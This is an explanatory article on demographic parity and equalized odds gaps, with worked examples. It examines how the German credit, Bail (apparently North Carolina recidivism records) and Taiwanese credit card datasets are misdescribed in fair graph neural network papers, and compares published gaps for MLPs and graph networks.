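# Demographic parity and equalized odds gaps on credit, recidivism and loan-default datasets: what they show about bias in a classifier

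## What do demographic parity and equalized odds measure?

Demographic parity and equalized odds measure how a classifier's decisions differ between groups of people. A classifier is a program that assigns each person to one of two classes, such as "will repay" and "will default". Lenders use classifiers to screen applicants, and courts in parts of the United States use them to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Demographic parity compares how often each group gets the positive prediction. Equalized odds compares how often the classifier is right and wrong about people in each group. Researchers usually report a gap, which is zero when the groups match, and many read a large gap as a sign of bias.

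Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, trace the ideas behind these metrics to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when researchers argued over whether standardized tests and hiring procedures were fair. That debate produced several of the definitions now in use, but it ended without agreement on what fairness is or whether to quantify it.

Many of the gaps reported in recent papers are computed on three public datasets. German covers bank clients and their credit risk, Bail covers defendants released on bail, and Credit covers credit card holders and whether they defaulted.

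### The table and the classifier

In these datasets, each row describes a person. Most columns hold features, such as the size of a loan or the number of past convictions, and one holds the recorded outcome, such as whether the person repaid. A learning algorithm fits a rule to some of the rows. Researchers then apply the rule to the remaining rows and compare its predictions with the recorded outcomes. They also choose one column, such as sex, race or age band, as the sensitive attribute, which defines the groups they want to compare. Other columns can carry much the same information. For example, Caton and Haas say that zip code may stand in for race, and income for gender.

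Write Y for the recorded outcome, with Y = 1 for the positive one. Write Ŷ for the prediction and S for the sensitive attribute. Four rates describe what happens in a group g:

- The base rate, P(Y = 1 | S = g), is the share of the group whose recorded outcome is positive.
- The selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | S = g), is the share of the group to whom the classifier gives the positive prediction.
- The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = g), is the share of actual positives that the classifier predicts to be positive.
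- The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = g), is the share of actual negatives that the classifier predicts to be positive.

Suppose a lender has records of 100 borrowers in group A, 70 of whom repaid, and 100 in group B, 50 of whom repaid. The lender's classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, and the lender approves everyone the classifier predicts will repay.

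| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 100 | 100 |
| Repaid | 70 | 50 |
| Repaid, and the classifier predicted it | 56 | 40 |
| Defaulted, but the classifier predicted repayment | 6 | 10 |
| All approvals | 62 | 50 |

The selection rate equals the true positive rate times the base rate, plus the false positive rate times one minus the base rate. For group A, this is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and for group B it is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50.

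### Demographic parity

Demographic parity holds when the selection rate is the same in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two sides, which for this lender is 12 percentage points. The formula does not include Y, so anyone with the decisions and the group labels can compute the gap without knowing who repaid. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey of fairness definitions, lists statistical parity, independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness as other names for demographic parity. Papers on graph models write the gap as ΔSP or ΔDP.

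Later papers usually cite *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) for the definition of demographic parity. The paper uses the distance between the two groups' outcome distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each outcome. When there are only two outcomes, this is the absolute difference in selection rates.

Dwork and colleagues described ways to satisfy demographic parity while treating people badly, and they did not recommend it as a general test of fairness. An organisation might deliberately select unqualified members of a group, so that their failures can justify excluding the group later. An advertiser might show an advertisement equally often to both groups, but choose people likely to want the product in one group and people very unlikely to want it in the other. They proposed comparing individuals instead, so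 that any two people who are similar for the task have similar chances of each outcome. This requires an agreed measure of similarity, which they acknowledged was among the hardest parts to supply.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised two objections to demographic parity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, crediting both to the earlier paper. First, a lender can approve the same percentage of each group and still choose badly within one. If the lender approved 50 people in each group, all of them repayers in A and all of them defaulters in B, the demographic parity gap would be zero. Second, a perfect classifier cannot satisfy demographic parity when base rates differ. A classifier that made no mistakes would approve 70 people in A and 50 in B, and its 20-point gap would be larger than the 12-point gap of the flawed classifier above.

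Both objections assume that the recorded outcome can be trusted. If the process that produced the record was biased, agreement with the record has little merit, and *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends statistical parity for such cases. It also warns that the measure misleads when the underlying base rates differ. The weight a demographic parity gap deserves therefore depends a good deal on whether Y is trustworthy.

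### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds as a replacement. It holds when, among people with the same recorded outcome, the prediction does not depend on the group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

For y = 1, this condition requires equal true positive rates across groups, and for y = 0, it requires equal false positive rates. The lender's classifier meets both requirements, so its equalized odds gap is zero even though its demographic parity gap is 12 points. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, but one that is accurate only for the majority does not. Hardt and colleagues hoped the criterion would push developers to collect data that predict well for every group.

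They also defined a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, this means people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in either group. Approval rates for people who would default can differ between groups.

Equalized odds consists of two equations, which can be combined into a single number in more than one way. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, takes the larger of the two differences, which is the usual meaning of "equalized odds gap". AIF360, another open-source toolkit, has a function that averages the two signed differences. These methods can give different results. Suppose that in group B the true positive rate falls to 0.7 and the false positive rate rises to 0.3, while nothing changes in A. The lender still approves 50 people in B (35 repayers and 15 defaulters), so the demographic parity gap stays at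 12 points. The equalized odds gap is now 10 points by Fairlearn's definition, but the signed average is zero because the drop in one rate cancels the rise in the other. *FairBalance* (2021) pairs the average with the difference in true positive rates, and if both are zero, equalized odds holds.

A zero equalized odds gap does not make an approval equally informative in both groups. Of the 62 people whom the lender approved in A, 56 repaid, or 90%. Of the 50 in B, 40 repaid, or 80%. The property that fails here is calibration. If R is the classifier's score, such as an estimated chance of repayment, calibration means that people with the same score have the same chance of the positive outcome in either group:

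P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = B), for every score r

*Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) describes proofs that such conflicts are hard to avoid when base rates differ between groups.

### How papers report the gaps

Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021) first brought German, Bail and Credit together as a set in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*. They turned the datasets into graphs for graph neural networks, models that make a prediction for each person from that person's features and those of linked people. The tables contained no links, so the researchers connected people with similar records. They chose gender as the sensitive attribute for German, race for Bail and age for Credit. Other researchers adopted the three graphs as test cases. In *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, Qian, Mao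 and colleagues (2024) described them as widely used but criticised how the links were made. The graphs remain in use. *Grad2Fair* (2026) has experiments on Bail and Credit, and *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) has results for German and Credit.

The paper by Agarwal and colleagues also contains a pair of formulas that recur throughout this literature:

ΔSP = |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)|

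ΔEO = |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1)|

ΔEO is the equal opportunity gap, because its formula contains only true positive rates, though the letters suggest equalized odds. Qian and colleagues use the same formula, and so does *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026). Liu, Chung and colleagues (2025) also use it in *Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing*. In *FairBalance*, "EOD" likewise stands for the equal opportunity difference. A reader who takes either abbreviation to mean equalized odds would wrongly assume that the metric also compares false positive rates.

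The difference can be large. If only the false positive rate in B rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in the lender example, the lender approves 40 repayers and 25 defaulters there, 65 people in all, against 62 in A. ΔSP is then 3 points and ΔEO is zero, which would look good in a results table, but the equalized odds gap is 30 points because the lender approves half of B's defaulters and a fifth of A's.

*FairGSE* (2025) notes that ΔSP and ΔEO are both zero for a model that predicts the positive outcome for everyone. The full equalized odds gap is also zero, because the false positive rate is 1 in both groups. A gap is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy or, better, its error rates.

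The formulas take absolute values, which hide which group is worse off. A 12-point gap appears as 12 whether it favours A or B. On German, for instance, ΔSP alone does not show whether a model disadvantages women or men. The size of the gap is also not always comparable between papers. Liu and colleagues give both the two-group formula and one for several groups, which takes each group's largest departure from the overall rates and averages these across the groups. The lender approves 56% of all borrowers, and each group's selection rate differs from that by 6 points, so the several-group formula gives 6 points where the two-group formula gives 12.

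The choice of "positive" outcome also needs checking. Hardt and colleagues had in mind the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or winning a promotion. Garg and colleagues point out that a positive outcome can also be a parolee's new crime, in which case the group with the higher selection rate is worse off. Swapping the labels leaves the absolute demographic parity gap unchanged. It also leaves the equalized odds gap unchanged, because the differences in the two error rates swap. But the equal opportunity gap can change. Take the classifier that approves half of B's defaulters, and let "positive" now mean default. The true positive rate becomes the share of defaulters whom the classifier rejects, which is 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. The people and decisions are the same, but ΔEO rises from zero to 30 points.

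Agarwal and colleagues describe the outcomes as "bail vs. no bail" for Bail and "payment default vs. no default" for Credit, but do not specify which outcome in each pair is the positive one. A ΔEO on Credit could therefore be measured on people who paid their bills or on people who did not.

### Different treatment or different base rates?

A gap might indicate disparate treatment or disparate impact, which discrimination law distinguishes. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of group membership, either intentionally or by using the attribute in the decision. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification. US regulators and civil rights groups disagree about the place of disparate impact in lending law. *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) covers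 a federal rule that drops it under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announces a lawsuit against the rollback.

The word "bias" obscures this distinction. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) starts from an international standards report that defines bias as any systematic difference in how a system treats people, objects or groups. By that definition, every useful credit classifier is biased, because it separates repayers from defaulters. The paper adds that unwanted bias and unfair outcomes can each occur without the other.

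More than one kind of classifier could produce the lender's numbers. The classifier may have no access to the group column and apply one rule to everyone, and the 12-point gap may arise only because fewer people in B repaid. Hardt and colleagues also showed how to equalize error rates deliberately, by giving each group its own cutoff score. A lender who did that would use group membership in every decision and could end up with exactly the same table of approvals.

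Researchers can test more directly whether a classifier uses the sensitive attribute by switching it in a person's record, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the prediction changes. The share of predictions that change is the flip rate, which Agarwal and colleagues call the "unfairness score". A classifier without access to the sensitive attribute has a flip rate of zero whatever its demographic parity gap, although it may still pick up group membership through something like a zip code.

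When a classifier trained on German, Bail or Credit shows a gap, the model may be treating people differently because of their group, or the groups may only have different base rates in the dataset. Hardt and colleagues proved that no test using only predictions, recorded outcomes and group labels can always tell such cases apart. They constructed two cases in which these three variables have the same joint distribution, although the best score uses group membership itself in one case and only a feature such as wealth in the other.

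## What do the German, Bail and Credit datasets actually record?

The meaning of a fairness gap depends on what the group and outcome columns record, and in German, Bail and Credit this often differs from what papers describe. The "sex" column in German does not separate women from men. Bail probably describes people leaving prison in North Carolina, not defendants on bail, and it may include a column that reveals most of the outcomes. Credit has the clearest origin, but its published descriptions are vague about where the age groups divide and which outcome is positive.

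### German: loans from the 1970s

German holds 1,000 loans that a regional bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Most fairness researchers have used *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), the release in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets. Hans Hofmann, a professor at the University of Hamburg, supplied the data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) found German in 35 of 558 articles on fairness, making it the third most popular dataset. The data behind Credit appeared in 11.

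Each row has 20 features, including the state of the borrower's checking account, the purpose and length of the loan, and how long the borrower had been in the same job. The label records whether the borrower paid every instalment on time. By that standard, 700 loans were good and 300 were bad. Papers often describe the label more loosely. For example, *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes it as whether a client's credit risk is high or low, which could be mistaken for the bank's own assessment. But the bank had already judged all 1,000 people creditworthy and lent to them, so the dataset contains nobody it turned down.

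"Good" is normally the positive outcome. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, use that convention, and so does *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022). These two papers also contain the counts needed to work out base rates by group:

| Group, as papers label it | Loans | Good loans | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 690 | 499 | 72.3% |
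| Women | 310 | 201 | 64.8% |
| Over 25 | 810 | 590 | 72.8% |
| 25 or under | 190 | 110 | 57.9% |

Outcome rates differ by 7.5 percentage points between the groups in the sex column and by 15 points between the age groups. A classifier that predicted every outcome in the dataset correctly would have the same demographic parity gaps.

#### The sex column

The German data combine sex and marital status in a single variable, and the 1994 documentation wrongly assigned each of its codes to one sex. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a report correcting this and other errors, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository released a corrected version of the data as *South German Credit* (2019). In that version, code 2, which researchers had taken to mean "female", covers single men as well as women who are not single, and the code table still has no clear place for widows. According to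 the repository, sex cannot be recovered from the variable.

The 310 "women" therefore include single men as well as women who were married, separated or divorced. The 690 "men" are men who were or had been married, plus any single women. The 7.5-point difference in base rates is a real difference between two sets of codes, but it does not show how repayment differed between women and men.

Fabris and colleagues call experiments that extract sex from German "noisy at best", and point out that researchers kept publishing them for years after the correction. Agarwal and colleagues extracted sex for their German graph in 2021, citing the UCI repository as their source. A 10-point gap between "men" and "women" on that graph could arise from marital status, sex, or both, so it is a poor guide to whether a model disadvantages women.

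Age does not have this problem, because the dataset records it in years. Le Quy and colleagues trace the usual cutoff of 25 to earlier fairness papers. However, the younger group's base rate is calculated from only 190 loans.

#### Oversampled defaults

The 70% repayment rate does not describe the bank's customers either, because whoever compiled the data sampled good and bad loans separately and included a far higher proportion of bad loans than the bank had. Oversampling bad loans makes it easier for a learning algorithm to tell the two classes apart, but it also widens the difference between groups.

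To see how much, suppose that a bad loan was five times as likely as a good one to enter the sample, whatever the borrower's group. (The true factor may be different.) Dividing the bad loans by five undoes the oversampling:

- For the "men", 191 bad loans become 38.2, and the base rate is 499 / (499 + 38.2), or 92.9%.
- For the "women", 109 bad loans become 21.8, and the base rate is 201 / (201 + 21.8), or 90.2%.

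The difference between the groups falls from 7.5 points to 2.7, and for age it would fall from 15 points to about 6. A perfect classifier's demographic parity gap would shrink by the same amounts, even though neither the bank nor the classifier treated anyone differently.

The equalized odds gap of a fixed classifier is less sensitive to oversampling defaults, because changing the mix of good and bad loans does not change its true or false positive rates. Oversampling can still affect the gap indirectly, because an algorithm trained on a sample with more defaults will usually refuse more people.

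#### Other features of the data

Some of the remaining errors matter less for fairness measures. The 1994 documentation reversed the codes for foreign workers, so that fewer than 5% of the borrowers appeared to be German. A classifier's predictions do not depend on what the codes mean, so the mistake does not change the measured gaps, but it would mislead anyone trying to explain a prediction. Someone also transformed the loan amounts using a formula that preserved their order but is now lost.

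Le Quy and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram that links variables when one helps to predict another. In the network for German, the label depended directly on the checking account. Among people with no checking account, 88.3% had good loans, compared with half of those with an overdrawn account. Sex and age were in a separate part of the diagram, with no path to the label. The survey treats such a path as a sign that a dataset is biased, so German would pass its test for both attributes, despite the 15-point difference in base rates by age. However, the fitting method penalises complicated diagrams and can leave out weaker relationships, so a missing link is not good evidence that the groups have equal outcomes.

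German remains popular despite all this. Fabris and colleagues think the basic merit of the three most popular datasets, which include German, is that they come from real human processes, include protected attributes and have different base rates across groups. If researchers favour datasets with unequal base rates, even accurate classifiers will tend to show demographic parity gaps on them.

### Bail: defendants or former prisoners?

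Agarwal and colleagues introduced Bail as a dataset of 18,876 defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. They cited as their source a 2015 article by Kareem Jordan and Tina Freiburger on how race and ethnicity affect sentencing. The sensitive attribute is race, given as Black or White.

They describe the label inconsistently. The main text has two classes, "bail" for people unlikely to commit a violent crime if released and "no bail" for people likely to commit one. In the appendix, the task is to predict who is more likely to commit "a violent or nonviolent crime" after release. Later papers repeat one version or the other. *Migrate Demographic Group For Fair GNNs* (2023) describes the label as whether the defendant gets bail, while *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* describes it as a violent or nonviolent crime.

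If the description of the population is right and all 18,876 people were released on bail, the label cannot be a bail decision, because that decision was the same for everyone.

#### The North Carolina match

A much older dataset fits the numbers better. Schmidt and Witte (1988), in *Predicting Recidivism in North Carolina, 1978 and 1980*, documented two groups of people leaving the state's prisons. The 1978 group left between July 1977 and June 1978 and has 9,327 records. The 1980 group left between July 1979 and June 1980 and has 9,549. Together they have 18,876 records, exactly the number in Bail.

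The number of columns also matches. The North Carolina files have 19 variables, one of which, RECID, records whether the person went back to prison. If RECID is the label, 18 variables remain, and Agarwal and colleagues list 18 features for Bail. The variables include race, age, marital status and criminal record, which fits their description of the dataset. They also call it the "Recidivism graph".

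An unrelated dataset would be very unlikely to agree on both counts, so the match is strong evidence that Bail is the North Carolina data under another description. This is still an inference, because Agarwal and colleagues do not mention Schmidt or Witte and give a different place, population and dates. If the benchmark's data file has column headings such as WHITE, RECID and TIME, it almost certainly contains the North Carolina data.

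The codebook defines the variables that matter most for reading a fairness result as follows:

| Variable | Meaning | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| WHITE | 0 if the person is Black, 1 otherwise | The "white" group includes Native American, Hispanic and Asian people |
| RECID | 1 if the person returned to a North Carolina prison during follow-up | The value 1 is the bad outcome |
| TIME | Months from release to return | Known only after the outcome |
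| FOLLOW | Months from release to the search of prison records in April 1984 | Differs between the two groups of releases |
| ALCHY, JUNKY | Serious alcohol problem; use of hard drugs | Always 0, without meaning, in incomplete records |
| PRIORS | Number of earlier imprisonments | −9 means the number is missing |
| SCHOOL | Years of schooling | 0 means the number is missing |
| FILE | Which of the researchers' samples the record belongs to | 3 marks an incomplete record |

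#### What the match would change

If the match is right, the people in the Bail dataset come from the North Carolina files and had been convicted and served a sentence. They were not defendants on bail, who are awaiting trial and may still be acquitted. A model trained on their records could be relevant to parole or to support after release, but it would provide little evidence about whom a judge should release before trial.

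The label would also be narrower than "crime". RECID is 1 only if the person returned to a prison in North Carolina before the records search. Someone who committed a crime and was never caught counts as 0, as does someone who went to prison in another state. The label also depends on the length of follow-up. Schmidt and Witte followed the earlier group for 70 to 81 months and the later one for 46 to 57, so someone who returned after five years would be labeled 1 in the earlier group and 0 in the later one.

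It is also unclear which outcome counts as positive. If RECID is coded as in the codebook, the positive outcome is a return to prison, so a higher selection rate is bad for a group and ΔEO covers only people who returned. The "bail" and "no bail" wording could suggest the opposite coding.

Missing data are a further problem. Of the 18,876 records in Bail, 8,519 (45%) lacked at least one variable that Schmidt and Witte needed for their analysis. They put these records in a separate sample and used the 10,357 complete ones to build and test their models, but Bail's total includes both groups. In the incomplete records, the alcohol and drug columns would be zero for everyone, including people with serious alcohol or drug problems. Unless somebody cleaned the data first, a classifier would also treat −9 as a number of earlier imprisonments and missing schooling as no schooling.

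The codebook does not break down returns by race, and Agarwal and colleagues publish neither group sizes nor outcome rates, so neither source gives the base rates. Witte's later report on the same data, *Improving Predictions of Offender Recidivism and Patterns of Offender Crime*, gives some evidence about the direction of the difference between races. Witte modeled how long people stayed out of prison, using 1,540 complete records from the earlier group and 1,435 from the later one. Being young, Black and male, having many earlier imprisonments, and having an alcohol or drug problem were all associated with returning sooner. This suggests that Black people in the data had a higher return rate. But the models held other characteristics constant, so they do not give the raw difference in base rates needed to interpret a demographic parity gap.

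#### A column that may contain the answer

The most damaging possibility is that the model's inputs include TIME, the number of months until a person returned to prison. A model that predicts whether people will return should not use this number, because it is unknown on the day of release and reveals the outcome.

For people who returned, TIME is the number of months until their return, rounded to the nearest month. For people who did not, it has no meaning, and Schmidt and Witte usually recorded it as zero and occasionally as the length of the follow-up period (FOLLOW). A simple rule could therefore predict a return whenever TIME is above zero and below FOLLOW, without any information about a person's character or criminal record. It would be wrong only for people who returned in the first two weeks, whose TIME rounds to zero, and for people who returned right at the end of follow-up.

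TIME is probably among the 18 features of Bail, though this is again an inference. Removing the label from 19 variables leaves 18, so TIME must be one of them unless someone added another column. Race was not removed, because Agarwal and colleagues needed it among the 18 to compute the flip rate.

The published accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking. Their ten models scored between 79.7% and 92.4% on Bail, which is high for predicting human behaviour years ahead. Witte reports that the models' predictions for individuals in the North Carolina research were "too imprecise to be of practical use", though those models predicted time until return and the report does not use AUROC. A leak would help to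 explain the difference.

On the other hand, a model that made full use of TIME should score close to 100%, and none of these did. The graph structure might explain this, since each person has 34 links on average and mixing in the neighbours' features could blur an individual's TIME. GraphSAGE, which handles a person's own features separately from those of the neighbours, scored best. That is consistent with a leak through TIME, but GraphSAGE might simply be a better model for this dataset. Training the same models with and without TIME would test this directly.

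If the leak is real, it affects the fairness figures as well as accuracy. A model that has access to the outcome makes few mistakes in either group, so its equalized odds gap will tend to be small and its demographic parity gap will move towards the difference in base rates. Both gaps would then largely result from the leak and would not show how a usable model treats the groups, since no usable model could have TIME as an input.

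### Credit: card holders in Taiwan

Credit's history is better documented. I-Cheng Yeh and Che-hui Lien published the original data in 2009, in a comparison of methods for predicting credit card default. The data cover 30,000 card holders in Taiwan in 2005. Agarwal and colleagues used a version that Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu had processed for a 2019 paper on recourse, the study of what people could change to get a different decision. This version has 13 features, including education, age, and summaries of spending and payment, while Le Quy and colleagues count 24 columns in the original. Results on the Credit graph and on the original table therefore come from models given different information.

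The label in Credit is whether the card holder defaulted on the next month's payment, a much shorter horizon than in German, where the label covers a whole loan. Someone who missed a single payment and caught up a month later could count as a defaulter. Everyone in Credit held a card, so they had already passed a lender's screening, as had everyone in German.

Le Quy and colleagues give the ratio of positive to negative cases as 1 to 3.52. About 22% of the card holders defaulted, so they count default as the positive outcome. For German, they count a good loan as the positive outcome. Comparing true positive rates across the two datasets would therefore mean comparing people who defaulted on their cards with people who repaid their loans.

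#### Which outcome is positive in the graph version?

Agarwal and colleagues do not say which outcome is positive for Credit, but readers can infer it from their results. They report the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds) and precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct). F1 is high only when both are high.

A model that predicts the positive outcome for everyone has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate b, so its F1 is 2b / (1 + b). That F1 is 88% if paying is the positive outcome (b = 0.78), but only 36% if default is (b = 0.22).

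The positive outcome in Credit appears to be paying rather than defaulting, judging by the F1 scores of the ten models that Agarwal and colleagues compared, which ranged from 81.7% to 85.0%. If default were the positive outcome, a model with such a score would have to find at least 69% of the defaulters (recall), who are a minority in the data, and be right about at least 69% of the people it flagged (precision). The models' AUROC was only 71% to 75%, far too low for that. With paying as the positive outcome, the same F1 scores are unremarkable, because most people in the data paid.

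The positive outcome in the graph version is therefore almost certainly payment, so ΔEO on Credit covers only card holders who paid.

The same reasoning supports "good" as the positive outcome in the German graph. A trivial model would have an F1 score of 82% with good loans as positive and 46% with bad loans as positive. The reported F1 scores range from 73% to 83%, again with modest AUROC. This reasoning does not settle which outcome is positive in Bail, where the base rate is unknown.

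#### The age groups

The graph papers use age as the sensitive attribute for the Credit dataset because Agarwal and colleagues did. Le Quy and colleagues list sex, marriage and education as the attributes that fairness researchers had used with the original table. Two papers can therefore both report a demographic parity gap on Taiwanese card holders while comparing different groups.

The age cutoff is also uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues give the groups as "25 or under" and "over 25". However, published counts for the graph put 2,685 people in the younger group, which is the number of card holders aged 24 or younger in the original data. Including the 25-year-olds would add more than a thousand. The real division is therefore probably between people under 25 and people aged 25 or over.

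That division puts 9% of the people in the younger group and 91%, or 27,315, in the older group. Since 78% of all card holders paid, the older group's repayment rate must be between about 76%, if every younger card holder paid, and 86%, if every one defaulted. The younger group's rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Agarwal and colleagues don't publish repayment rates by age group, so anyone interpreting a demographic parity gap on Credit first needs to count the outcomes by age in the data file.

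### The three datasets compared

Each base rate below is the share of records with the outcome named in the row above it. The Bail entries describe the North Carolina data, which is assumed to be the same dataset, except where they give Agarwal and colleagues' description.

| | German | Bail | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A regional bank in southern Germany | North Carolina prisons; described as US state courts | Card holders in Taiwan |
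| Period | 1973–1975 | Releases in 1977–78 and 1979–80; described as 1990–2009 | 2005 |
| Records | 1,000 | 18,876 | 30,000 |
| People | Borrowers whose loans the bank approved | People leaving prison; described as defendants on bail | People who already held a card |
| Label | Paid every instalment on time, or not | Returned to a North Carolina prison, or not | Defaulted on the next month's payment, or not |
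| Positive outcome | Good loan | Return to prison, if the codebook's coding was kept | Payment in the graph version; default in Le Quy and colleagues |
| Sensitive attribute in the graph version | Gender | Race | Age |
| Group sizes | 690 "men", 310 "women" | Not published in the codebook | 27,315 aged 25 or over, 2,685 under 25 (probable cutoff) |
| Base rates | 72.3% and 64.8% | Unknown; probably higher for Black people | 78% overall; unknown by age |
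| Main defects | Sex cannot be recovered; bad loans oversampled | Origin misdescribed; 45% of records incomplete; TIME may reveal the label | Cutoff and positive outcome poorly documented |

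## What gaps do classifiers show on these datasets?

Published demographic parity gaps range from less than 1 to 42 percentage points on the German dataset and from about 1 to 21 on Credit, while most on Bail are between 3 and 10. Every study used the same people and outcomes, so most of this spread comes from the models and how researchers trained them. On German, whether the model links people to each other matters more than most other choices.

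A perfect classifier's demographic parity gap equals the difference in base rates between the groups, which makes it a useful baseline. Agarwal and colleagues left out the group counts for Bail and Credit, but Qian and colleagues later published them. On Bail, 41.4% of one racial group and 33.9% of the other have the positive label, so a perfect classifier would have a gap of 7.5 points. On Credit, 78.4% of the older card holders and 72.8% of the younger ones paid, so the gap would be 5.6 points. On German, it would be 7.5 points using the flawed sex column.

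### A classifier without links

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network that predicts each person's outcome from that person's row of data alone. Logistic regression and boosted decision trees, two common tools for credit scoring, do the same, but their gaps may differ from the MLP's.

Qian and colleagues trained MLPs on all three datasets and averaged the results over five runs. The demographic parity gap was 7.3 points on German, 0.8 on Bail and 2.3 on Credit. The equal opportunity gaps were 3.3, 4.4 and 1.8 points, respectively. None of the demographic parity gaps exceeded that of a perfect classifier.

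These figures probably understate the MLP's gaps a little. For each model, the researchers chose the version with the smallest gaps among those close to its best accuracy. The MLP's accuracy was also only 71.4% on German and 76.9% on Credit, where approving everyone would have given 70% and 78%. A model that seldom refuses anyone has little room for a gap. This objection is weaker on Bail, where the MLP's accuracy was 88.1% and always predicting the more common outcome would have given only 62%.

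### Turning the tables into graphs

Agarwal and colleagues built their graphs to test NIFTY, a method for training graph neural networks to be fair and stable. They scored the similarity of two people as 1 / (1 + d), where d is the distance between their feature values. They linked two people if their score was at least 80% of the highest score on German, 60% on Bail and 70% on Credit. On average, each person had 44 links on German, 34 on Bail and 96 on Credit.

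The most common graph neural network in these studies is the graph convolutional network (GCN). One layer of it works as follows:

1. It multiplies each person's features by a matrix of weights, which training adjusts.
2. It replaces each person's result with a weighted average over that person and everyone linked to them.
3. It applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output to a classifier.

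In symbols, the layer computes

H = σ(ÂXW), with Â = D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2)

X holds the features and W the weights. A has a 1 for each linked pair, I links each person to themselves, D counts each person's links, including the one to themselves, and σ is the non-linear function. If person i is linked to d_i other people and person j to d_j, then j's features enter i's average with weight 1/√((d_i + 1)(d_j + 1)). For someone linked to 44 other people, their own record therefore has a weight of 1/45, or about 2%, and the rest of the average comes from other people.

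*Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes this averaging as smoothing. The network computes a list of numbers for each person, called a representation. Drawing on earlier proofs, the paper treats averaging as one step towards minimising the sum, over all links, of the squared differences between linked people's representations, scaled by how many links each person has. Averaging therefore gives the classifier more similar representations for linked people, whether or not they are alike in what matters for repayment.

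Agarwal and colleagues trained five kinds of graph network, first without any fairness method. The table gives the demographic parity gap in points, with the equal opportunity gap in brackets.

| Plain network | German | Bail | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 41.9 (31.1) | 8.5 (5.9) | 10.8 (8.7) |
| Infomax | 36.8 (29.0) | 7.4 (3.0) | 14.6 (12.3) |
| GraphSAGE | 23.8 (15.1) | 1.8 (2.2) | 15.7 (13.5) |
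| Jumping Knowledge | 20.1 (9.8) | 7.6 (4.3) | 12.7 (9.5) |
| GIN | 14.9 (8.3) | 9.9 (6.8) | 13.5 (11.2) |

On the German credit dataset, the GCN's gap was more than five times that of a perfect classifier. The gap also varied widely among the five types of network, although all of them used the same people and links.

The paper does not report equalized odds gaps, but its figures for the GCN on German allow a rough estimate. Repayers make up about 70% of the data, so the 31-point difference between groups in their approval rates contributes about 22 points to the 42-point demographic parity gap. Unequal base rates could add or subtract about 5 points at most. The other 15 to 25 points must come from defaulters, who make up 30% of the data, so their approval rates would have to differ by roughly 50 to 80 points. The equalized odds gap was therefore probably much larger than the 31 points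 reported for repayers.

NIFTY makes an altered copy of the graph by switching the sensitive attribute, adding noise to other features and removing a few links. Training then penalises differences between a person's representations in the two versions. NIFTY was designed mainly to lower the flip rate, but the group gaps usually fell too. The GCN's demographic parity gap fell to 15.1 points on German and 3.2 on Bail. Its ranking accuracy (AUROC) also fell, from 74.0% to 70.3% on German and from 86.5% to 81.4% on Bail. The demographic parity gap widened in two cases, from 10.8 to 12.4 points for the GCN on Credit and from 1.8 to 6.4 for GraphSAGE on Bail.

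### The same people with and without links

These results do not show how much of each gap came from the table and how much from the links. Qian and colleagues tested this by training a GCN and an MLP on the same data and choosing the final version of each by the same rule.

| | German | Bail | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap, MLP | 7.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Demographic parity gap, GCN | 36.7 | 7.4 | 11.5 |
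| Equal opportunity gap, MLP | 3.3 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Equal opportunity gap, GCN | 28.8 | 4.3 | 9.6 |
| Accuracy, MLP | 71.4% | 88.1% | 76.9% |
| Accuracy, GCN | 71.5% | 84.5% | 73.6% |

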